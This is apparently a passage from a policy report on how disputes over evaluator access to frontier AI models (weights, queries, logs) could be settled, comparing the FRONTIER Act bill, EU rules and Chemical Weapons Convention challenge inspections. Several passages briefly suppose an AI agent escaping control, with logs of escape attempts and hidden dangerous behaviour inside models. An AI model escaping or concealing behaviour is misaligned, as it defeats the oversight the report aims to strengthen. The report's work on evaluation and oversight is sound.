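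Section 5(e) does not mention weights. The IVO would argue that weights are part of the developer's "systems", and the developer could answer that nobody needs a copy of them to assess a safety framework. The outcome might depend on the plan that the IVO submitted to get its licence. The plan must describe the IVO's tests and methods, and the Commerce Department must find every element adequate. If the approved plan includes tests on the model's internals, the developer would struggle to argue that access to them is unnecessary. The bill gives developers no role in approving the plan, though they could comment on the general licensing rules when the department drafts them.

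The developer has a better argument for setting conditions on access. It may impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In the running example, it could probably insist that the IVO work with the weights on the developer's premises. Section 4, which requires a separate annual audit of a wider group of developers, expressly allows the developer to require on-site review and forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials. The better reading is that these measures are ordinary examples of the reasonable security rules allowed under section 5, though an IVO might argue that Congress left them out of that section on purpose.

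### No appeal over access

The bill has no procedure for settling a dispute between a developer and an IVO over access. Section 5 provides a review procedure for disputes over redactions in published reports, and Section 8 provides hearings and court review for emergency orders that restrict a model, but neither applies when an IVO asks for weights and the developer refuses.

The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report to the Commerce Department, and it may refer the refusal to the Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general. The attorneys general can ask a court to order access and to impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that withheld the weights for 100 days and then lost in court could owe up to $100 million.

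The developer would therefore get a hearing before it had to pay or open the model, as it would under a contest-first rule. But the penalty could cover the days it spent waiting for that hearing, so it would be under pressure to comply first. The bill has no separate defence for a developer that refused in good faith. There would be no violation if the court decided that the weights were not reasonably necessary. Even if it decided that they were necessary, it could set a low penalty, because the $1 million is a maximum. That discretion would help the government answer a challenge based on *Ex parte Young*.

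Waiting for the government to sue would be expensive, so the developer could try to sue first and ask for a declaration that the demand goes too far. Unlike the mining law in *Thunder Basin*, the FRONTIER Act does not send access disputes to a special commission, so it would not clearly rule out such a lawsuit. But the demand would come from a private assessor, so the developer could not easily challenge it as a final agency decision, the way the Sacketts challenged the order about their land. The developer would have a stronger case if the Commerce Department had ordered an extra assessment under section 5(h), for example after a model escaped.

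The gap also hurts the IVO, which cannot go to court itself to get access. The strongest pressure it can apply is to tell the government, in its report, what the developer withheld. It has good reason to ask for extensive access, because it can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be unsafe. The developer has some influence too, since it chooses the IVO. Section 5 does not stop it from replacing a demanding IVO with a more accommodating one, though licensing rules might.

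A developer could lose its trade secrets through an IVO's carelessness. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If a theft of weights did not lead to a catastrophe, that protection would probably not apply, so the developer could still sue for breach of contract. A careful contract is therefore worthwhile, but a judgment against a small assessor would hardly cover the value of a frontier model.

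Congress could fill the gap with a short clause sending access disputes to a neutral expert and suspending the daily penalty until the expert rules. The Commerce Department might create a similar procedure itself, because the bill lets it adopt other rules reasonably necessary to run the system. However, a departmental rule probably could not suspend a penalty that the statute imposes.

### Emergency orders

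Section 8 is much stricter. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would take effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.

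The developer can then apply for a hearing. The Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The nuclear rules use the same phrase, but the right to see the evidence makes the FRONTIER Act fairer to the recipient. But the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, and the bill does not require that officer to be independent of the department.

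The following timetable assumes that the developer applies on the last day allowed and that the Secretary issues a final order on day 42.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must comply within the timeline it sets |
| 10 | The last day to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | The last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer sues in the federal district court in Washington |
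| 52 | The last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

Suing does not suspend the order. The court can suspend it only if it finds the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill's weakest point is the period before a final order. Apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the developer may never get ordinary judicial review of the shutdown. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days. Under section 8, the company would have received a written explanation and could have applied for a hearing, but the shutdown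 could still have ended before any court had power to review the evidence.

Under the bill, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. Section 8 would also be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June directive, however. Section 8 would not protect developers from restrictions based on lesser dangers, so the government could have cited a risk that fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and relied on export controls as before.

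It makes some sense to require developers to obey a shutdown order immediately but not a demand for weights. A developer that wins its challenge can switch the model back on, although it will have lost customers. If the government is right, people could die because of a delay. A copy of the weights is harder to take back. But this argument supports giving the developer a quick ruling on the weights, not leaving the question open until a prosecutor decides to sue.

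CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story from October, describes a draft with more protection for developers. Citing Politico, it reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, so a neutral party would make the decision from the start. The draft would also require independent evaluation, which the companies could pay for if payment did not depend on the result. After its experience in June, Anthropic had a clear interest in making the government go through a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

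### What the public would learn about a dispute

Even if an IVO reports that a developer withheld access, the public might not find out. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove information where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy or its methods of preventing risk, but it must describe and justify what it removes.

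Stating that the IVO asked for weights and did not get them would seldom reveal a trade secret, but a developer might still argue that the surrounding details would help an attacker. Only the Commerce Department, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, not journalists or researchers, can start a review of a redaction. The department then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was lawful. The bill also exempts the assessment reports that the department holds from the Freedom of Information Act.

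The government would see more than the public, because the IVO would send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove a complaint about access before officials read it. Today's voluntary system offers the public even less. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

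### Making release depend on access

Other bills would pressure developers by keeping their models off the market. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the voluntary NSA tests mandatory. Developers would have to give the agency access before first releasing a model and again before deploying a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, and possibly another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

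Gottheimer says that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances would partly address a developer's worry about who handles its weights, but the developer could still object that the NSA does not need the weights for a particular test.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. De Mooy proposed a similar default for the voluntary framework, and this one has the same weakness if the time limit starts before access is complete. A developer could hand over the filtered model, argue about the rest for two months and then claim the right to release. If the time limit started only after full access, the developer would lose sales for as long as it argued, even if the NSA was asking for too much.

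A harsher Senate bill, S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, and a violation would cost $1 million a day. The bill sets no special procedure for challenging a request, so a developer that objected to handing over weights would have to keep its model off the market or find a way to bring an ordinary lawsuit.

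Tying access to release protects the public from an untested product while the parties argue. Neither the FTC's procedure nor section 5 of the FRONTIER Act does this. But it puts little pressure on a company that mainly uses a model internally. It also gives the government great power over a company that needs to launch soon. Such a company may hand over its weights to avoid a month's delay, whether or not the request is lawful.

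### State laws and the bills' prospects

State law could add to these duties or remain the only law if Congress does nothing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not give outside evaluators a general right to access and test a model. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Trahan's office lists both laws and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of state laws that the FRONTIER Act would override.

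The bill's preemption clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing new duties for developers on independent verification. The clause expressly covers any duty to provide access to models, weights, training data or source code for an outside assessment. A state therefore could not make up for the federal bill's lack of a quick appeal by creating its own access duty that includes one. It could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

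In early December 2026, Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). States could then presumably keep stricter access rules, and a developer might face different demands in different states. The reported changes would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but they do not include a procedure for access disputes. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the new version, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

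None of the federal bills had become law by then. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November, it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, but the law firm considered the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain because a Republican president would remain in office. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could easily add an appeal over access when they did.

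## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, has the quick procedure for access disputes that the FRONTIER Act lacks. A member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in that country. The inspected state can dispute the boundary of the site and cover items unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors proceed during the dispute, and the state must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

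The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A Director-General runs its staff, and an Executive Council of 41 member states oversees them. Article IX of the treaty establishes the right to demand an inspection (reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the deadlines (in the same site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). The annex is as binding as the articles, according to the site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

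### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

Before demanding an inspection, a suspicious state can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from the other state, which must give one within ten days. France took part in a joint request of this kind in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The treaty encourages states to talk first but does not require it.

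The accusing state must name the treaty provisions at issue, describe the suspected violation and supply all appropriate information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41 votes. Without that majority the inspection goes ahead, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed.

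The Council may have to vote without knowing where the site is. The request must give the site's size and type, but the accusing state can supply the location later, as long as the Director-General can pass it on at least 12 hours before the inspectors' planned arrival.

A panel could screen demands for model access in the same way. The panel might stop a demand aimed at a company that has no general-purpose model, but it would not help the developer in the running example, because a demand for the weights may be excessive but is hardly frivolous or clearly outside the purpose of an evaluation.

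The treaty leaves such doubtful cases to negotiation on the spot and a later review, in which the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. A similar rule for AI could require a regulator to reimburse a developer for an abusive demand.

### Arguing at the fence

The main deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. The table shows the latest time for each step at a site the state has not declared to the OPCW, if the two sides never agree on a boundary.

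| Hours after arrival | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the requested site |
| 24 | The state has proposed its own boundary, called the alternative perimeter, and talks at the point of entry end |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the alternative perimeter, where talks can continue |
| 108 | The alternative perimeter becomes final, and the inspectors get access inside the perimeter originally requested |

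The convention allows 36 hours for reaching the site and 72 hours for negotiating there. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

If there is no agreement on the perimeter, the inspected state's alternative applies. That alternative must include the whole of the requested perimeter, so the state can make the inspectors wait further from a building but cannot exclude the building from the inspection.

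While they wait at the perimeter, the inspectors may use monitoring instruments and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it. They can also photograph the exits and inspect departing vehicles, though not people or private cars.

For an AI model, queries could take the place of inspection at a site's perimeter. Evaluators would start testing the unfiltered model by hour 36, while they negotiated with the developer over access to the weights. The developer could propose how and where they would examine the weights, but could not exclude the weights from the evaluation entirely. By hour 108, it would have to provide some form of access to them.

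The equivalent of watching the exits would be to record the model's digital fingerprint and log every change or transfer. Under the treaty, the state may wait until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive to start watching the exits, which is usually at least a day after it learns of the inspection. A developer could replace a model in far less time, so the recording and logging would have to start as soon as the developer received notice.

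The treaty's limit on negotiation would suit AI better than its limit on inspection. If evaluators arrived at 9 a.m. on a Monday, they would have access by 9 p.m. on Friday. If the 84 hours for inspection started then, they would end at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, well within the two weeks in the running example. But 84 hours is far less than the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. A law that copied the treaty should therefore limit the time for negotiation and allow as much time for testing as the evaluators need.

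The treaty's procedures are faster at sites that a state has already declared. If the requested perimeter fits within the declared one, the declared boundary normally applies and the inspectors must reach it within 24 hours. For most kinds of declared site, the briefing and discussion before they enter may take no more than three hours. An AI regulator could save time in the same way by agreeing in advance with each developer on a list of the model's components and a secure place to examine them.

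### What the inspected state may hide

Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors can see, under an arrangement called managed access. The state may protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and Part X lists ways to do so. Each method has a possible equivalent in a model evaluation.

| Protection in the treaty | Possible equivalent for a model |
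|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Removing customer data and unrelated research from the evaluators' workspace |
| Covering displays, stores and equipment | Letting evaluators run tests on the weights without viewing or copying them |
| Covering computers and electronics | Hiding the design of the hosting system behind an interface |
| Logging off computers and switching off data displays | Disconnecting systems that the evaluation does not concern |
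| Testing samples only for listed chemicals and their traces | Running an agreed check that returns only "yes" or "no" |
| Letting inspectors choose a share of the buildings or rooms at random | Letting evaluators choose a share of the logs, training files or model versions at random |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Letting one named evaluator examine the most sensitive component |

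The restricted chemical test is a good model for questions with a definite answer. A laboratory can report that a sample contains a nerve agent without revealing what else the factory makes. Similarly, a program could compare fingerprints and report whether the model under test is the one the developer sells. This kind of test is much less useful for finding hidden behaviour, because nobody has a complete list of what dangerous behaviour looks like inside a model.

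Random selection is less likely to find evidence when it is rare. Suppose 10 of a developer's 1,000 log files show an agent trying to escape. Evaluators who choose 100 files at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one file shows an attempt, their chance is 10%. The evaluators must also choose the files themselves from a complete list, or the developer could leave out the incriminating ones.

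A state that withholds something from inspectors must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The developer in the running example could offer activations and run the evaluators' own code on the weights. It would then have to explain how this answered the question behind the demand, which is a heavier duty than offering a test it prefers. However, evaluators have no equally simple way to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas inspectors can see from a doorway that a small room contains no chemical reactor.

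The inspectors also have a duty to begin with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, use only the methods necessary to clarify the suspicion, and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant. An evaluation of a model would usually start with queries. Nobody from the accusing or the inspected state may serve on the team, although the accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. A similar rule would keep a competitor's staff out of an evaluation that the competitor had requested.

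The weak point of managed access is that nobody rules on whether the alternative proof is good enough. A state may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation, but inspectors cannot tell what is under a cover until someone removes it. They can only report how much access they had and whether it was enough for their task, and the Council then decides what to do. An AI regulator who suspected concealment would probably want a faster answer than this process gives.

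### A procedure nobody has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That still appeared true in late November 2026, despite several serious accusations that year.

In July, the United States demanded "immediate, transparent and unrestricted access" for inspectors in Sudan, whose army it accuses of using chemical weapons, and confirmed a second round of sanctions (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). Sudan denied the accusation but later offered to cooperate with the OPCW (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). In November, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*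 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero) still asked Sudan to complete its own investigation. The same week, 34 countries and the EU called on the OPCW to identify those responsible for using riot-control agents in Ukraine (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). None of these accounts mentions a request for a challenge inspection.

The OPCW attributes the lack of requests for challenge inspections to the kind of threats states now face. States have preferred ad hoc missions, such as those in Syria, Iraq and Malaysia. Other missions went to Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, where the host government wanted help. These missions partly explain the lack of requests, but the treaty's drafters wrote Article IX for states that would not invite inspectors.

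An accusing state also has reasons to hesitate. It must supply information that may expose its spies, and the accused state might demand an inspection in return. The accused may have five days or more between the notice and the inspectors' entry, so the inspectors may find nothing even if the suspicion was right. The accused could then claim that the inspection had cleared it.

Deterrence is the explanation most favorable to the treaty. Perhaps states do not build secret chemical weapons factories because they fear an inspection. The accusations about Sudan and Ukraine are weak evidence against this, because they mainly concern the use of chemicals in war, for which the treaty has separate inspection rules. But challenge inspections may deter less if nobody ever requests one, and some American officials and outside analysts have warned that this could happen.

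States have sometimes chosen much harsher measures than a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection would have tested the procedure, though Syria might have obstructed it.

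The OPCW continues to train its inspectors. In April 2025, 18 took a course in diplomatic negotiation, and in May, 13 rehearsed complex scenarios with real chemical agents in Slovakia. But some member states have not made basic arrangements for inspectors to arrive quickly. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about the radio frequencies its inspectors could use. A team that had to settle these details first could miss deadlines measured in hours.

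An exercise can test whether a team knows the procedure and has the right equipment, but not how a government with something to hide would behave as the 108-hour limit approached, or whether inspectors would accept its alternative proof. The limit is therefore a carefully negotiated estimate of what is feasible, and an AI law that used the same limit would need its own trials with real models.

No dispute has ever reached the stage of perimeter talks or managed access, so the lack of use is not good evidence against either. It does suggest that a procedure may go unused if someone must make a formal accusation to start it. Routine inspections require no accusation and have a long record. The United Kingdom received 227 OPCW inspections between 1997 and 2025, according to figures in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons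 Act* (2026), and none of the five in 2025 left an unresolved issue. An AI regulator that tested every frontier model on a regular schedule would get similar practice, and its arrival would not imply that the developer had done something wrong.

### When the inspected party is a company

The treaty's duties fall on states, so each state must use its own law to make private companies admit inspectors. In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act requires companies and universities that work with certain toxic chemicals to admit OPCW inspectors. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection without the owner's consent. Part X allows such rules by letting a state take account of its constitutional duties on property and searches, but the state must still try to resolve the suspicion by other means.

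The government also does the negotiating, and its interests may differ from the company's. It might reveal a trade secret to prove the country's compliance with the treaty, or keep inspectors out of an area that the company would gladly show them. A developer that negotiates directly with an AI regulator can represent its own interests.

States got generous terms partly because nobody can easily force a sovereign state to open a building. If a state refuses, the OPCW cannot fine it or send in the police, and depends on other governments to apply pressure. A legislature has much more power over a developer, so it has less reason to let the developer's proposal prevail when talks fail. It could keep the treaty's deadlines but give the final decision to a neutral expert.

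A company may also need protections that a state does not. Governments have diplomats and lawyers on call, while a small developer might struggle to prepare a secure alternative within 24 hours. Under a 108-hour limit, a European developer could still apply to a court for interim relief, but the judge would have only four and a half days to decide.

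## What the cases have in common and what a workable duty would contain

The older regimes and the new AI rules differ most in what happens to the disputed material between the demand and the ruling.

| Regime | Rule | Who decides the objection | How fast | Protected meanwhile | Penalty for refusal | What a winner gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model access | Comply first | EU General Court | Perhaps days for a provisional freeze, probably a year or more for a judgment | Nothing, unless the judge suspends the demand | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Annulment, probably deletion of copies |
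| EU competition law | Comply first | EU courts | Nine days for Facebook's freeze, years for most judgments | Some letters to lawyers, some personal data | Fines, including daily ones | Exclusion of the evidence |
| FTC demands | Contest first | The FTC, then a federal court | 40 days at the FTC, then weeks or months | Everything the company challenges | Normally none before a court order | Nothing to return |
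| US clean-up orders | Comply first, unless there is "sufficient cause" to refuse | Federal court | No fixed time | Nothing | Daily fines and up to triple damages | Reasonable costs with interest |
| Nuclear plant inspections | Comply first | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, afterwards | No fixed time | Only what the plant's own security rules protect | Fines and action against the licence | Little, because the inspector has already been inside |
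| Immediate nuclear orders | Comply first | The agency's licensing board, then its commissioners | About 15 days expected, 42 in Shea's case | Nothing | Fines and action against the licence | An end to the order |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspections | Managed access | Nobody on the spot, the Executive Council afterwards | Access within 108 hours of arrival | Items unrelated to chemical weapons | Political pressure only | Perhaps some costs, if the request was abusive |
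| FRONTIER Act bill, evaluator access | Contest first, but penalties can build up | Federal court, if an attorney general sues | No fixed time | Everything the developer withholds | Up to $1 million a day if it loses | Nothing to return |

Danger explains part of this pattern. Nuclear inspectors get in at once because a reactor fault could cause harm before a hearing, and a company may have to start cleaning up toxic waste before a judge reviews the order. It also matters whether the government can give back what it takes, since it can repay the cost of a clean-up but can't make a disclosed secret secret again. Regimes that demand secrets early therefore tend to shield some of them. EU competition law protects letters to lawyers, for example, and the chemical weapons treaty lets inspected sites cover some equipment.

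The differences between these rules reflect legal tradition as well as risk. The FTC and the EU's competition officials collect much the same business documents, and an old email is usually still good evidence if it arrives a few months late. Yet American companies can normally withhold the documents until a court has heard their objections, while European companies normally have to hand them over first. This is because American courts distrust penalties that apply before a hearing, while EU law presumes that an official act is lawful until a court annuls it. Finding the industry that most resembles frontier AI therefore won't settle which rule developers should face.

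The AI Act is unusual among the comply-first regimes because it covers model weights, which are very easy to copy, and has no special protection for them. Under the European Commission's July regulation, if the Commission wants to disclose a business secret from its file, the company gets a week to object. If the Commission overrules the objection, it must wait at least another week before disclosing the secret, which gives the company time to ask a judge to suspend the disclosure. The regulation doesn't give a developer the same week before it hands over a model's weights.

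None of these regimes guarantees a neutral ruling on the substance within two weeks. Facebook's freeze came before the judge had weighed its objections, and the chemical weapons treaty provides for no ruling. An AI law meant to secure both speed and a neutral decision would have to create a new mechanism.

### Weighing the two errors

Any rule a legislature chooses will sometimes produce the wrong result, and a simple calculation can show which mistake does more harm on average. Let p be the chance that a demand is unlawful, L the loss from delaying a lawful test, and H the irreversible harm of unlawful access.

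A comply-then-contest duty does damage when the demand was unlawful, so its expected cost is p × H. A contest-first rule does damage when the demand was lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L. Complying first is therefore better if

(1 − p) × L > p × H.

In 1986, the American judge Richard Posner used an inequality of this form to decide when a court should grant a preliminary injunction.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the demand is unlawful, and that delay would do 10 units of harm. The harm from unlawful access depends on what the evaluators get. In the table, this harm is 1 unit for queries, 6 for weights that evaluators inspect on the developer's premises, and 60 for a copy of the weights that leaves the premises. These numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary because only the ratio between the two harms matters.

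| Access demanded | H | Cost of complying first | Cost of waiting | Better rule | Answer changes if p exceeds or falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 0.3 | 7 | Comply first | 91% |
| Weights inspected on site | 6 | 1.8 | 7 | Comply first | 62.5% |
| Exported copy of the weights | 60 | 18 | 7 | Contest first | 14% |

So a regulator's demand calls for different rules for different components, even when the chance that it is unlawful is the same. Waiting would make sense for a developer that objects to queries only if it were almost certainly right, while one that objects to exporting its weights would need only about a one-in-seven chance of being right.

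All three inputs are very uncertain. No court has ruled on a demand for model access under the AI Act, so nobody can calculate p from past cases. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, the Commission claims it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, but a lead negotiator of the Act disagrees. For a model still in testing, p might therefore be 10% or 50%, depending on whom one believes. At 50%, the loss would be 5 units from waiting and 0.5, 3 or 30 from complying, so the three answers would stay the same.

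The loss from delay is harder to estimate because it depends mostly on rare disasters. It also depends on whether people are using the model. If the developer keeps the model off the market and out of its own operations, L might be 2 instead of 10. The loss from waiting would then be 1.4 units, less than the 1.8 from on-site access, so the developer could reasonably contest on-site access too. A developer that wants more time to argue can therefore strengthen its case by suspending the model.

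A model's greater danger favours faster access mainly where access creates little risk of theft. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, delaying its test could do more harm, but so could the theft of its weights. If the danger multiplies L and H by the same factor, the better rule stays the same.

Some of these answers depend more than others on the values of p and L. For p between 10% and 50% and L between 3 and 30, complying first is always better for queries. It is also better for on-site weights in most of that range, but not if the demand is as likely to be unlawful as lawful and the loss from delay is only 3. For an exported copy, the answer changes from waiting to complying first if the demand is probably lawful and the loss from delay is large. At p = 10% and L = 30, for example, the expected loss is 27 units from waiting and 6 from handing over the copy.

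The case for a copy is weaker than that example suggests, because evaluators rarely have to choose between a copy and nothing. Suppose on-site work gives them nine-tenths of what they need. Waiting for the copy then delays only the last tenth, so L falls from 10 to 1. H also falls, from 60 to 54, because the developer has already accepted the risk of on-site work. With p at 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 units from waiting and 16.2 from exporting the copy.

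Research on auditors' needs supports this way of counting, at least for some tests. Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns from deeper access and describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power. They suggest that if a developer cannot safely reveal a model's internals, the two sides can discuss whether more data or computing power would make up for it. For example, a developer could offer a million extra queries while the parties argue about access to the weights. But such substitutes don't work for every test, as their experiment on detecting a cheating developer showed.

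A fast ruling changes the result even more than a good substitute does. If a year's delay causes a loss of 10 units that builds up evenly, a week's delay causes a loss of about 0.2 units. With a 30% chance that the demand is unlawful, the expected loss from waiting a week is about 0.13 units, far less than the 1.8 units from on-site access, so a short pause would be worthwhile even for on-site work. The same arithmetic would justify a pause for queries at 30%, but a developer will seldom have such a good argument against queries. At 5%, immediate access for queries is the better choice again. Losses also don't build up evenly when an agent has just escaped, because the first week may be the one that matters.

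The calculation leaves out how people respond to the rule. Developers will object more often and with worse arguments if every objection brings a pause, and regulators will ask for more than they need if every demand brings immediate access. A workable procedure has to deter both.

### Published proposals for resolving audit disputes

Researchers have written much more about what auditors should see than about how to settle a disagreement over it. The main proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want companies to be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at defined points in an audit. The auditor would record the company's objections, and the final record could include them to show readers how the auditor dealt with them. Any remaining disagreements would go to arbitration or something similar, which must not "significantly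 delay or obstruct the overall audit".

That last condition rules out a pure contest-first rule. But the paper's passage on disputes deals mostly with an auditor's findings, and it doesn't say who would arbitrate, how quickly, or what would happen to a disputed component in the meantime. The paper also proposes arbitration for disputes over redactions, and it recommends that the audit report state any exclusions from its scope and the reasons for them, including a denial of access.

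*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes letting researchers inside AI laboratories, or their managers, appeal an audit of their work to a review board. The board would consider notes or recordings of the audit, normally meet both sides, and could assign a different team to repeat the audit. This is a sensible remedy for a bad finding, but it doesn't help a developer that has already disclosed too much, and a second audit would expose confidential information to more people.

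Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. She points out that a developer could hide almost anything behind "appropriate redactions" and calls for an adjudicator to settle disputes and a regulator to keep a confidential unredacted copy. The FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, takes a similar approach to reviewing redactions by letting the Commerce Department examine the full report in private.

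Khan also criticises how OpenAI's plan handles missed deadlines. A government body would have to test the most capable models before release, but if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In her words, "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A procedure for access disputes needs the same care with deadlines, because a party that benefits from a missed deadline has a reason to cause one.

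### Elements of a workable duty

The following design is inferred from these proposals, the older regimes and the calculation above. It does not describe any existing law, and none of the published proposals contains all of it.

The demand should list each component separately, with the reason the test needs it and where evaluators would use it, and state plainly whether the developer has to comply. The AI Office's first requests for information show how a demand can leave that last point unclear. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and dates them to 24 August 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Mondaq explains that under the rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a wrong answer can bring a fine. The rules for models are stricter,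 and a model developer that took the title literally might have ignored the request and risked a fine from the Commission.

The developer should give evaluators access to everything it does not dispute as soon as it safely can, without waiting for the final deadline. It should keep the disputed components where they are, unchanged, and lodge the model's digital fingerprint with an outside body. Only evidence of tampering would justify giving an encrypted copy to a custodian, and someone else should then hold the key.

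A standing panel should rule on disputes over scope and conditions within days. It might consist of a lawyer, an engineer who knows how to secure a model and a specialist in evaluations, none of whom works for the regulator or a developer. They would need security clearance before a dispute begins, since vetting them afterwards could use up the whole two weeks. Such people are expensive. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, partly because it could pay more than the government does. That body could also house the panel. The caseload should be manageable, since there are only about five frontier developers by Khan's count.

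The panel would decide whether the test needs the component and, if so, choose the safest arrangement that still allows the test to work. A court would decide whether the regulator has any power over the model. The panel has to see the test plan to judge what the test needs, but the developer must not see it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors fix their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they know the results. The regulator could give the panel a sealed copy of the plan, which would also make it harder for the regulator to later invent a reason for needing the weights.

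A developer that complies must not lose its right to contest the scope of the evaluation. It should be able to state in writing that it grants access under protest and reserves all its rights, and the law should provide that a court can still hear the challenge after the evaluators have finished. The regulator loses nothing from this protection, because it still gets access.

A developer that objects on time, gives reasons and offers a serious alternative should pay no penalty for the days before the panel rules. Otherwise, a week of argument could cost it $7 million at the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate. If the developer refuses to obey the ruling but promptly asks a court to suspend it, the penalty should have a low cap until the court makes its first decision. Full penalties should apply after that decision, or from the original deadline if the objection was frivolous. The European Commission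 could announce part of this policy under existing law, since the current text of Article 101 already requires it to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine.

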